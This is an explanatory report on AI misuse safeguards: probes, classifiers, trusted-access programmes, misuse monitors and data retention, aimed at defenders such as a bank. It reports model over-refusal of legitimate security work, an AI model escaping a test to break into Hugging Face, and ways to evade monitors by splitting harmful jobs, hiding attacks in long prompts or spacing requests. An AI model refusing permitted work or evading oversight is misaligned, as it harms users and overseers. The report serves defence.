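After the 2025 demo, Anthropic had given a general response to successful attacks. It argued that the demo graded every answer immediately, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were correct. It added that in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and then fix the weakness. This is a reasonable defence of the system as a whole, but it relies on Anthropic noticing the attempts, which is a separate task from blocking them.

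Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows that probes can also fail because a prompt is long. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with hacking, then hid attacks in prompts of nearly a million tokens, mostly ordinary computer code. If a probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, one harmful sentence barely changes the result. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring token tends to raise false alarms, because a few of a million harmless tokens will score high by chance. The team had the most success averaging scores over stretches of ten tokens and taking the highest average.

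| Method | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed after an AI model had disguised them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe: most suspicious tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Probe: highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts would also have worked, but at 22 times the expense. As at Anthropic, a combination did best. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes of this kind into its public Gemini products.

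The last column is relevant to Anthropic's claim that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal signals. The three probes in the table missed more than 40% of the disguised attacks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Other probe designs did better, and one missed only 23%. But the only two probes that beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on these attacks also flagged more than 13% of harmless long prompts. Hacking may be a harder subject than weapons, and Google's probes read only the request, while Anthropic's also follow the answer. But Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt, and low cost is a safer argument for probes than resistance to attack.

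### What a deployer can add

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that safety tools could also serve censors, compares what it takes to alter a model at each stage. Changing the training data takes enormous computing power and access to the developer's whole pipeline. Changing the model's later training takes access to its weights. Adding controls around a running model takes little computing power and only modest skill. The paper treats this ease as a danger, but it helps a bank that wants to add such controls.

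| Layer | Bank renting a model through an API | Bank running a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Can only ask the supplier what it removed | Can choose a model whose developer filtered the data |
| Refusal training | Only if the supplier offers further training | Yes, with a risk of weakening what is there |
| Classifiers on input and output | Yes | Yes |
| Probes | No, unless the supplier gives access to activations | Yes, with retraining for each new model |

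The risk in the second row can affect even a bank with no bad intentions. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained models on harmless encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although the effects of data filtering lasted. A bank that trains a downloaded model on its own customer-service records should therefore retest the model's refusals afterwards.

The simplest classifier is an ordinary language model prompted to judge whether a text is harmful. It takes an afternoon to set up, but if the judging model is as large as the assistant, it can double the cost of every message. Several companies publish smaller guard models, which are classifiers with downloadable weights. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights and sorts text into categories of harm that the deployer can adjust, and Google's ShieldGemma comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion, according to the Frontier Model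 Forum. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" grade between safe and unsafe, which deployers can choose to block or allow. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about whether a text breaks a written policy that the deployer supplies.

That last design would suit the bank best. A ready-made category such as crime is too broad to capture the bank's rule on what the assistant may say about fraud checks. The financial crime team could write that rule in a page, with examples of allowed and forbidden answers, and revise it without training a model.

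A guard model may not apply the policy it is given. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained general-purpose models to recognise requests for help with hacking and then changed the instructions. Some models had learned a broader rule and flagged misinformation and chemical hazards even when asked only about hacking. Others ignored the new question and still answered yes to the harmful requests when asked whether the user was French. More training in following general instructions largely fixed both problems.

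Martin and Roger did not test the published guard models, so the bank would have to check for itself. It could run the same fifty customer messages through the guard model under two policies, one that forbids any discussion of fraud checks and one that permits it. If the verdicts are the same, the model is applying a rule from its training, and the financial crime team's page has no effect.

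## How can a guardrail stop attackers without blocking legitimate users?

Even a classifier that applies the right policy makes mistakes, and its operator has to decide whether to accept more missed attacks or more false alarms. A lower blocking threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users, such as nurses and security engineers. Because nearly all requests are harmless, even a very low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correctly caught attacks.

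### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. That gives 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so under 2% of the alarms are real.

More generally, let π be the share of exchanges that are dangerous, t the share of dangerous exchanges that the classifier catches, and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then πt / (πt + (1 − π)f). In the example, π is one in 100,000. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about one in 105,000, which is about one-fiftieth of 0.05%.

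Of the classifier systems Anthropic has published, the one that uses the least compute refused about 0.05% of real traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that an earlier system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. If 0.38% were the false-alarm rate, the same 95 true alarms would come with 38,000 false ones.

A two-stage design like Anthropic's can remove most of the false alarms. For example, if the second classifier confirms 95% of the dangerous exchanges that reach it and 2% of the harmless ones, it removes 98% of the first classifier's false alarms.

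| Set-up | Dangerous exchanges caught, out of 100 | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, 0.05% false positives | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| One classifier, 0.38% false positives | 95 | 38,000 | 0.25% |
| The 0.38% classifier, then a second check | 90 | 760 | 11% |
| The 0.05% classifier, then a second check | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The second check misses about five more dangerous exchanges. The developer can make up for some of these misses by lowering the first threshold. But the 2% may be optimistic, because a harmless message that one classifier flags as an attack is more likely than most to be flagged by another.

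The 95% is harder to check than the false positive rate. A developer can estimate false positives by reviewing a sample of flagged exchanges, but nobody knows how many dangerous exchanges went unflagged. Tests with known attacks are only a partial substitute, because they measure the catch rate only for techniques the developer already knows about. For example, when Claude Fable 5 returned after its withdrawal in June 2026, its new classifier blocked the one jailbreak technique behind the episode in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

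An overall false positive rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Suppose security staff account for 1% of the 10 million exchanges but 80% of the 5,000 false alarms. The classifier then wrongly flags 4% of their exchanges and about one in 10,000 of everyone else's.

### Requests that serve both attackers and defenders

Guardrails wrongly flag so many requests from security staff because attackers ask for the same things. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws, which could be routine testing or the start of a break-in. If the two requests are worded identically, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone.

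The framework proposes that developers judge such requests on five properties. Two estimate the potential harm, and two estimate the benefit to defenders, including how often legitimate users make such requests. The fifth, technical complexity, affects both harm and benefit. These properties are a sounder basis for a decision than the user's stated purpose, which anyone can invent. But everyone who sends the same request gets the same ruling, so a rule that helps defenders also helps some criminals.

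Legitimate and dangerous work also overlap in biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both examples to explain why the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. This included a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless but too similar to dangerous ones for the classifier to separate reliably.

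In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed that margin by rewriting the classifier's policy to describe harmless uses in detail, consulting outside experts and retraining the classifier. These changes cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly get through, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't. Better classifiers can reduce mistakes about harmless questions, but people still have to decide how to handle questions that are both useful and dangerous.

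### How often defenders are refused

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured refusals in 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber defence competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. A model built with an emphasis on safety refused 19.5%, a frontier model 10.2% and an open-source model 6.6%.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The effect persisted even when the user said the work was authorised. Vocabulary explains only part of the problem, because the percentages imply that about 5% of the requests contained such words and that those requests account for roughly one refusal in eight. No criminals asked for help in the competition, so the results don't show how many attacks the same caution would have prevented.

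Refusals do the most harm in an emergency. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an essay for Cisco Talos, is named after the time defenders lose when a model won't take apart a piece of malware or explain a working exploit. Its main example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which an OpenAI model carried out after escaping from a test. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, but the change delayed its response. Bianco points out that hosting such models is Hugging Face's business and that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly.

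Bianco also writes that attackers avoid this penalty entirely, which is an overstatement. In the logs his colleagues at Talos collected, hackers mostly used closed models, and some had to argue with them repeatedly to get anything done. But one switched to an uncensored model after meeting refusals, as Bianco would predict.

Software developers have run into the same guardrails while securing their own products. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer could have applied for an exemption but objected to waiting several days, handing over a passport and giving up data protections. Instead, the engineer used GLM 5.3, running on European servers, to prove that the flaw was real, help fix it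 and check the fix.

### The case for accepting some false alarms

Anthropic defends its biology restrictions by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, and that without a broad classifier it would have had to delay the model's release by weeks or months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, makes a similar argument about the whole system. Users who complained about the classifiers, he writes, were comparing Fable with an unrestricted version that Anthropic was never going to release to everyone. Without the classifiers, they would have had Anthropic's weaker model, Opus, all the time instead of in about 5% of sessions.

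A rough calculation shows why a developer might accept thousands of false alarms. If each one wastes £10 of somebody's time, the 5,000 in the example cost £50,000. The classifier is worth having if the 95 dangerous exchanges it stops would have caused more than about £530 of harm each, on average. Help with a biological weapon could easily exceed that average, even if it had only a tiny chance of leading to an attack. The guardrail is harder to justify when a false alarm delays a hospital's response to a break-in, because that delay could cost far more than £10.

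Guardrails prevent only the harm that an attacker couldn't have done with another tool, and Anthropic and Bianco disagree about how much that is. Anthropic argues that its strongest models could give attackers help they can't find elsewhere. Bianco believes that downloadable models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If he is right, guardrails stop few attackers, but a blocked defender also has a good substitute. If Anthropic is right, guardrails prevent more harm, but each wrongful refusal also hurts defenders more. Either way, developers have good reason to look for something better than a flat refusal.

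### Partial answers and weaker models

One option is to help with only the safer part of a task. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, can find flaws in software but doesn't write exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber safeguards per session. Part of the drop comes from allowing a kind of work that the old rules blocked, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifiers have become. The new rules also don't help people in techtipsy's position, who need to know whether a published exploit works against their own service.

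A guardrail can also pass a flagged request to a less capable model. At Fable 5's launch, when a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was notified. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A user whose innocent question is flagged still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Because this does less harm than a refusal, the developer can set a stricter threshold.

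Falling back to a second model works only if that model is much less useful to an attacker, and that can change as smaller models improve. By October 2026, Anthropic was describing Opus 5.5 as its most capable cyber model and restricting some of its abilities too. The fallback model therefore needs its own guardrails, and a defender may be refused twice, as Techtipsy complains.

Telling the user about the switch also shows an attacker which wording sets off the classifier. Anthropic initially planned to weaken Fable's answers to requests about developing advanced AI models, for example by altering the prompt, without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic but dropped the plan within 48 hours, according to Mowshowitz. Secrecy would have been especially harmful in security work, where an engineer might mistake a deliberately weakened answer for evidence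 that a system was safe.

A simpler alternative for a bank's customer assistant is to pass a flagged conversation to a member of staff, who can look at the customer's account before deciding. This is practical for a few dozen conversations a day, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users can't do it for every alarm.

### Trusted access

If the text of a request can't show whether the person is a defender, the developer can check the person. Trusted access gives vetted users capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. This fits the earlier calculation because, compared with the public, verified professionals probably send a smaller proportion of dangerous requests and a much larger proportion of harmless requests that look dangerous. Strict classifiers therefore prevent less misuse and block more legitimate work in this group.

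Anthropic offers its strongest model under two names, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Vetted users can apply for Mythos through separate programmes for cyber and life sciences work, and approval in one field doesn't loosen the safeguards in the other.

OpenAI's scheme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for users willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The company now calls it Daybreak. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports that it reaches thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations. The table compares it with Anthropic's scheme, drawing on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and guidance from OpenAI.

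| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work, such as incident response and malware analysis | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations | Blue, for individuals and organisations |
| Attacking systems with the owner's permission | Red Team Access, for organisations only, with up to 75 users | Red, for approved organisations only |
| Most sensitive access | Specialized Access for testing systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users and a review involving the US government | The GPT-6 Cyber model, for Red organisations with separate approval |
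| Identity checks on individuals | Government photo ID, and possibly a live selfie | Identity verification |
| Account security | Multi-factor sign-in and API keys replaced at least weekly, with stricter rules for higher tiers | A physical security key for individuals; separate requirements for organisations |
| Work for customers | Needs separate approval for each service or product | Not allowed under ordinary approval; a partner programme exists |
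| Data | Anthropic keeps data for monitoring, unless the organisation has an exemption | Approval doesn't include zero data retention |

Applicants for the higher tiers must provide evidence of their work as well as their identity. A company's own red team must show Anthropic that it belongs to an established security programme, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report. Even approved users may not use the models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data.

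What a user can do depends heavily on their access tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests on advanced requests, such as getting past authentication or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them under standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the guardrails around the model, but the model still refuses, whereas OpenAI trained the Cyber version to refuse less. A penetration tester would gain almost nothing from Blue, but the test left out the ordinary defensive work that Blue is for.

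One advantage of Anthropic's scheme for individuals is that its lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2. Blue doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals can't apply for Red.

### What can go wrong with vetting

Approval can take longer than an emergency allows. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but Red Team decisions are currently taking longer because of demand. After approval, an administrator may still have to turn on access for the right people. Both companies warn that approved users may still have requests refused, so even an organisation that applied early needs another way to work during an incident.

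The identity checks require people to trust an AI company with sensitive documents. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's scheme with banks' "know your customer" checks, which include closer scrutiny of higher-risk customers. Vetting has limits, since some criminals pass banks' checks too. A passport also proves only who a tester is, not that a server's owner has agreed to a particular test.

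Techtipsy's objection about data was only partly right. Anthropic lets organisations that already have a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos keep that exemption for internal security work. It also plans to let eligible companies hold the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. An independent developer on an ordinary paid plan is unlikely to have such an exemption, so the objection still applies to people like techtipsy.

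Small firms find it harder to qualify for offensive work. A testing firm can enter Anthropic's Red Team tier by showing a recognised accreditation, a recent public credit for discovering a flaw, or certain other proofs. A smaller firm without any of these must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide a recent redacted report or client reference. A capable one-person firm that has only done confidential work could therefore fail to qualify. The rules have a reason, since a criminal can register a company in an afternoon, but they favour established firms.

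An applicant's location and customers also affect who gets access. OpenAI's scheme isn't available in every region. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants have limited recourse. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, while OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but the users had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

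Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, should run tiered access rather than leaving it to developers. Companies selling a powerful security tool would then no longer decide who may use it, and rejected firms could have somewhere to appeal. Approval could also become slower and more political. The US government is already involved in Anthropic's top tier, which may not reassure a power company in another country.

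Vetting also makes approved accounts more valuable to thieves. Someone who steals a login to a Red tier account gets the vetted user's capabilities without passing any checks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI responded by requiring individual members to sign in with a credential tied to a physical device. A thief can't copy that credential by tricking the owner into typing a password. But a member who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

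Anthropic's weekly replacement of API keys limits how long a stolen key works. It would have interrupted the French-speaking activist who spent a month using other people's keys, but a week still leaves time for heavy misuse. The intruder in CrowdStrike's case sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys, and organisations will have to use short-lived credentials that their own systems issue automatically.

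The bank's security manager should apply for access before an incident, limit it to the staff who investigate attacks, and keep it separate from the customer assistant. Under Anthropic's rules, the bank can't lend its access to an outside testing firm, so the firm has to apply for its own. Bianco recommends tracking how often models refuse security work and having a fallback ready. The bank could do this by running a few old investigations through both its main model and a downloaded one every few months. It would then know before an emergency which tasks the main model refuses and whether the downloaded one can do them.

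## How is misuse found when each request looks harmless?

Even when a provider checks customers' identities and classifies each exchange, a patient attacker can split a harmful job into requests that a good guardrail would rightly allow. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) call this a decomposition attack, in which the requests achieve a harmful goal together but not individually.

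In one fictional example, a user asks an agent to look up a company's staff portal. The user later asks for an email written from the IT department's point of view, a new email account, a mailing to the company's employees and a spreadsheet of the replies. An IT contractor might ask for any one of these. Together they make up a phishing campaign, and the replies contain passwords. The user also mixes in unrelated, harmless requests, which makes the sequence harder to notice.

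### What a monitor has to remember

A classifier that reads only one request and its answer will probably miss this campaign, at least in its early steps. The monitor needs the whole conversation. If the user starts a new session for each step, it also needs records of the earlier sessions. If the user works from several accounts, it needs evidence that links them, such as a shared payment card or the same unusual file.

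Suppose one account in 100,000 is running an attack, and that each request in the attack is three times as common among attackers as among other users. A single request raises the odds that an account is running an attack to 3 in 100,000, which is far too low to act on. Ten such requests from the same account would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and raise the probability to about 37%. If the attacker sends each request from a different account, the odds for each account stay at 3 in 100,000 until somebody links the accounts.

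This calculation treats the requests as independent evidence, but they aren't. An authorised tester who sends one is quite likely to send the other nine, so the real chance would be lower than 37%.

Sometimes misuse is visible only in the pattern of requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a jailbreak method in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, requests made with stolen credentials also look ordinary one at a time, and only a departure from the account's normal behaviour reveals the theft.

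A longer history doesn't help much unless the monitor uses it well. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several sets of code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, and the only one that caught it kept a running record of suspicious signs.

### From a signal to a ban

The process starts with signals such as a classifier's score, a run of refused requests, a sudden jump in traffic, or a tip from another company. Software groups these signals by account and over time, and passes the worst groups to a person. Under Anthropic's standard rules, staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

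The reviewer has to decide whether the pattern has an innocent explanation and, if not, what to do. A warning is appropriate if the user may not have known the rule, and a ban if the misuse is clear, though a determined criminal can get around a ban by opening another account. Investigators may also want to watch an account for a few days to learn who else is involved, but the user could do harm in the meantime.

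Business accounts need more care. If the developer closed the imaginary bank's account, every customer of the bank would lose the assistant, even though the culprit might be one employee or somebody with a stolen key. The developer would usually do better to cancel the key that was misused and call the bank.

A referral to the police makes most sense when there is an identifiable victim or a danger to life, because a mistaken referral can seriously harm an innocent person. But the law requires OpenAI and other developers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps images flagged as possible abuse material for manual review, even for customers whose data it otherwise doesn't store.

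### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well automated monitors spot misuse within a single conversation. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of an agent at work. An open model, Gemma 4, generated the agent's actions and simulated the results of its tool calls, starting from material published by other researchers.

The transcripts include 1,165 jobs split into steps, and half of these jobs are harmful. Another 582 are harmful jobs with harmless requests mixed in. In 2,828 more, something the agent reads contains a planted instruction. The agent obeys it in 1,881 of these and ignores it in the other 947, which count as harmless. The remaining 1,644 copy the start of a harmful conversation, but then the agent refuses to continue.

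The team compared 17 monitor set-ups. Most were ordinary language models that rated how suspicious the conversation was, from 1 to 10, as it went along. Some assessed content, meaning the apparent purpose of the messages, while others assessed the agent's actions.

The main score is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold or on how rare misuse is. The table shows the AUC for four of the monitors, along with the share of harmful transcripts in which the first alarm came at the right time.

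| What the monitor reads and judges | Split-up tasks: AUC | Split-up tasks: first alarm on time | Planted instructions: AUC | Planted instructions: first alarm on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message; judges the action | 0.90 | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| The whole conversation; judges the intent of the tasks | 0.96 | 17% | 0.52 | No usable setting |
| The whole conversation; judges the agent's current action | 0.95 | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
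| Passages that one model quotes from the conversation and another rates | 0.95 | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

The result in the first row is surprisingly good for a monitor with no memory. The requests in a split-up task may look harmless, but eventually the agent has to do something that doesn't, such as logging in with another person's password. The benchmark may overstate this advantage, because the team told Gemma the goal of each task to help it understand the requests, and Gemma sometimes acted on the goal before the user had asked it to.

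The monitor scored 0.52 because it judges content, and every transcript in that part of the benchmark contains a planted instruction. The harmful and harmless transcripts differ only in how the agent responded, so the monitor detects an attack in both. Even at its strictest setting, it flagged 63% of the harmless ones. Such a monitor could still help a bank that wants to know when somebody has tried to plant an instruction, but it can't show whether the attack worked.

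### Alarms at the wrong moment

Pramod and colleagues judge a monitor's timing against a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes with the tool call that carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls within the window. In the phishing transcript, which has 72 messages numbered from 0, the window runs from message 25, when the agent sets about sending the email to staff, to message 68, when it starts sending stolen financial information to the attacker.

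With thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of harmless transcripts, most monitors raised an alarm at some point in 78% to 96% of the harmful tasks that had been split up. But the first alarm fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of those tasks, and nearly all the other first alarms came too early.

Many early alarms came when the agent was only preparing to do harm. In the phishing transcript, the agent drafts the fraudulent email at message 14, but an alarm there counts as a miss because the draft does no harm until someone sends it. The monitor in the second row of the table was at a further disadvantage because it also rates the user's messages, and it often flagged a request just before the agent agreed to it. After the team adjusted for this, that monitor did about as well as the one in the third row.

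Whether an early alarm is a mistake depends on what the alarm triggers. If it stops the agent automatically, it should come only after there is evidence of harm. If it goes to a human investigator, a draft of a phishing email is well worth reporting, and earlier is better. The researchers inspected 21 early alarms, and all but one came after something harmful had already appeared in the conversation. The low timing scores are therefore a bigger problem for automatic blocking than for investigation.

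The scores are too favorable in other ways. The team chose thresholds on the same transcripts it used for scoring. When it chose them on separate transcripts, the timing results for split-up tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. An AI model labelled the message where each window opened, and a second model picked the same message in only 27 of 40 transcripts. A 10% false alarm rate would be far too high for most real services.

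Monitors also handled refusals poorly. With most of the models tested, even monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The monitor in the second row usually gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10. A reviewer might want to know what the user had asked for, but there was no harmful action to block.

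Giving a monitor memory also takes more compute. A monitor that rereads the conversation after each of n messages reads n(n + 1)/2 messages. The split-up tasks with harmless requests mixed in averaged about 42 messages. At that length, the monitor reads 903 messages, compared with 42 if it reads each one once. Checking only after the agent's messages reduces the total, but a provider would still want a system that uses less compute to choose which conversations to monitor this way.

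The benchmark doesn't cover the hardest cases, because every split-up task takes place within one conversation and the main results don't include attackers who adapt to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues consider, in theory, an agent that hands out parts of a job to other agents. They suggest watching this coordinating agent, since its record contains every request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a criminal operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. But a provider can't watch the coordinator if an attacker runs it on a private machine with a downloaded model. The provider then sees only the parts of the job that reach its service.

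### Thirty days of records

Linking requests across sessions requires someone to store them, and many business customers have paid to prevent that. Under zero data retention, a provider does not store a customer's prompts or responses. Its safety systems check each request as it arrives and then discard it.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, beginning with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Consumer accounts didn't change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Help Net Security observes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful" time but did not show that 30 days was the right number.

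Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, by Anthropic, a company that lets another firm store sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Some companies also work under rules about who may see legally privileged documents, drug-safety reports or nonpublic financial information. Anthropic's reviewers lack the training and clearance that these companies' staff have to read such material.

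Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. On 1 September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic there for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. It sends any alerts to the customer. A public beta opened in November.

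OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule, but after Anthropic's September announcement the two companies' plans looked much more alike.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
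| Where the records are | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys |
| Which people can read them | Approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after an automated flag | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer; OpenAI learns only the category and severity |

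Under both newer systems, software from the provider or its cloud partner still reads the content, so customers have to trust that nobody else can. Outsiders had no way to check this when OpenAI announced its system. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that the technical details would come in a white paper planned for September. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research considers the design entirely feasible but sees verifying it as the difficulty.

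Anthropic has also let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention until they can move to the new system. Its real-time classifiers still apply to them, but the argument for the 30-day rule was that such checks miss patterns, so Anthropic is accepting that gap for now.

### More work for the customer's security team

Gogia argues that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. Anthropic's system sends alerts, called Safety Cases, that contain no prompts or responses. The bank's analysts can feed these alerts into the software they use for other security alerts, but they have to look up the conversations in the bank's own storage to find out what happened.

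Suppose an alert at 2 a.m. on a Saturday suggests that someone has stolen an engineer's API key. An analyst needs to read the conversations, check whether the engineer was working at the time, cancel the key and find out what else the thief reached. Under the 30-day rule, a reviewer at Anthropic might have read the flagged requests and contacted the bank. Now, if nobody at the bank looks at alerts until Monday, the thief can keep using the key all weekend.

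The storage also needs protection, because it holds prompts and responses that the provider didn't previously keep and that an intruder would find useful. The security manager has to add it to the inventory, limit who can read it, and make sure that employees under investigation can't delete their own records.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists code execution and uploaded files among the features that zero data retention does not cover, under either the old version or the new one. It warns customers not to rely on the service to block these features, so an engineer who uses one may leave data with Anthropic without noticing. The new version does not accept new batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests for later processing.

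The bank may be able to avoid most of this for its customer assistant. The retention rule covers only the Fable and Mythos models, so an assistant running on a less capable Claude model can stay under the old terms. If only the fraud analysts need Fable, the bank can turn on 30-day retention for their workspace alone, provided its contracts allow it.

The bank must also do some of the monitoring itself, because only it knows which requests came from the same person. All its customers reach the model through the bank's own account, so they may look like a single user to the developer.

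### What the provider may no longer see

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim or when one employee is misbehaving, but badly when the customer is the attacker. A front company set up to misuse a model would learn from the alert that someone had noticed. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which should keep out most front companies, and continues to run real-time classifiers. OpenAI's version is somewhat safer because OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, which it can use to decide whether to act.

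That puts honest customers at a disadvantage. OpenAI's staff would be judging conversations they can't read, and a customer who wants to appeal may have to hand over those conversations, which the system was designed to keep private.

Attacks spread across several customers are harder to detect. A thief with keys from ten companies could send one part of a job through each. If the software examines each company's records separately, it will find ten fragments, and an analyst at one company can't see the fragments at the other nine. In its announcement, Anthropic promises analysis across sessions and accounts but doesn't explain whether that extends from one customer's storage to another's. Pogorelec reports that on Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. This makes it even harder for anyone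 to connect the parts of an attack.

Anthropic has not disclosed the length of its rolling window either. Help Net Security notes that the length matters to anyone trying to work out what an attacker could hide by spacing requests further apart. Keeping it secret makes sense, because an attacker who knew the window was 30 days could wait 31 days between steps. But the secrecy also prevents the bank from working out which slow attacks its own staff would have to find.

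## How are agents kept from obeying instructions planted in what they read?

Even a monitor that spots every hijacked agent may do so only after money has left the bank, so it would be better to prevent or limit the harm beforehand. Training and detection make an agent less likely to follow planted instructions, and containment limits the harm it can do when it follows one anyway.

### One email, from inbox to refund

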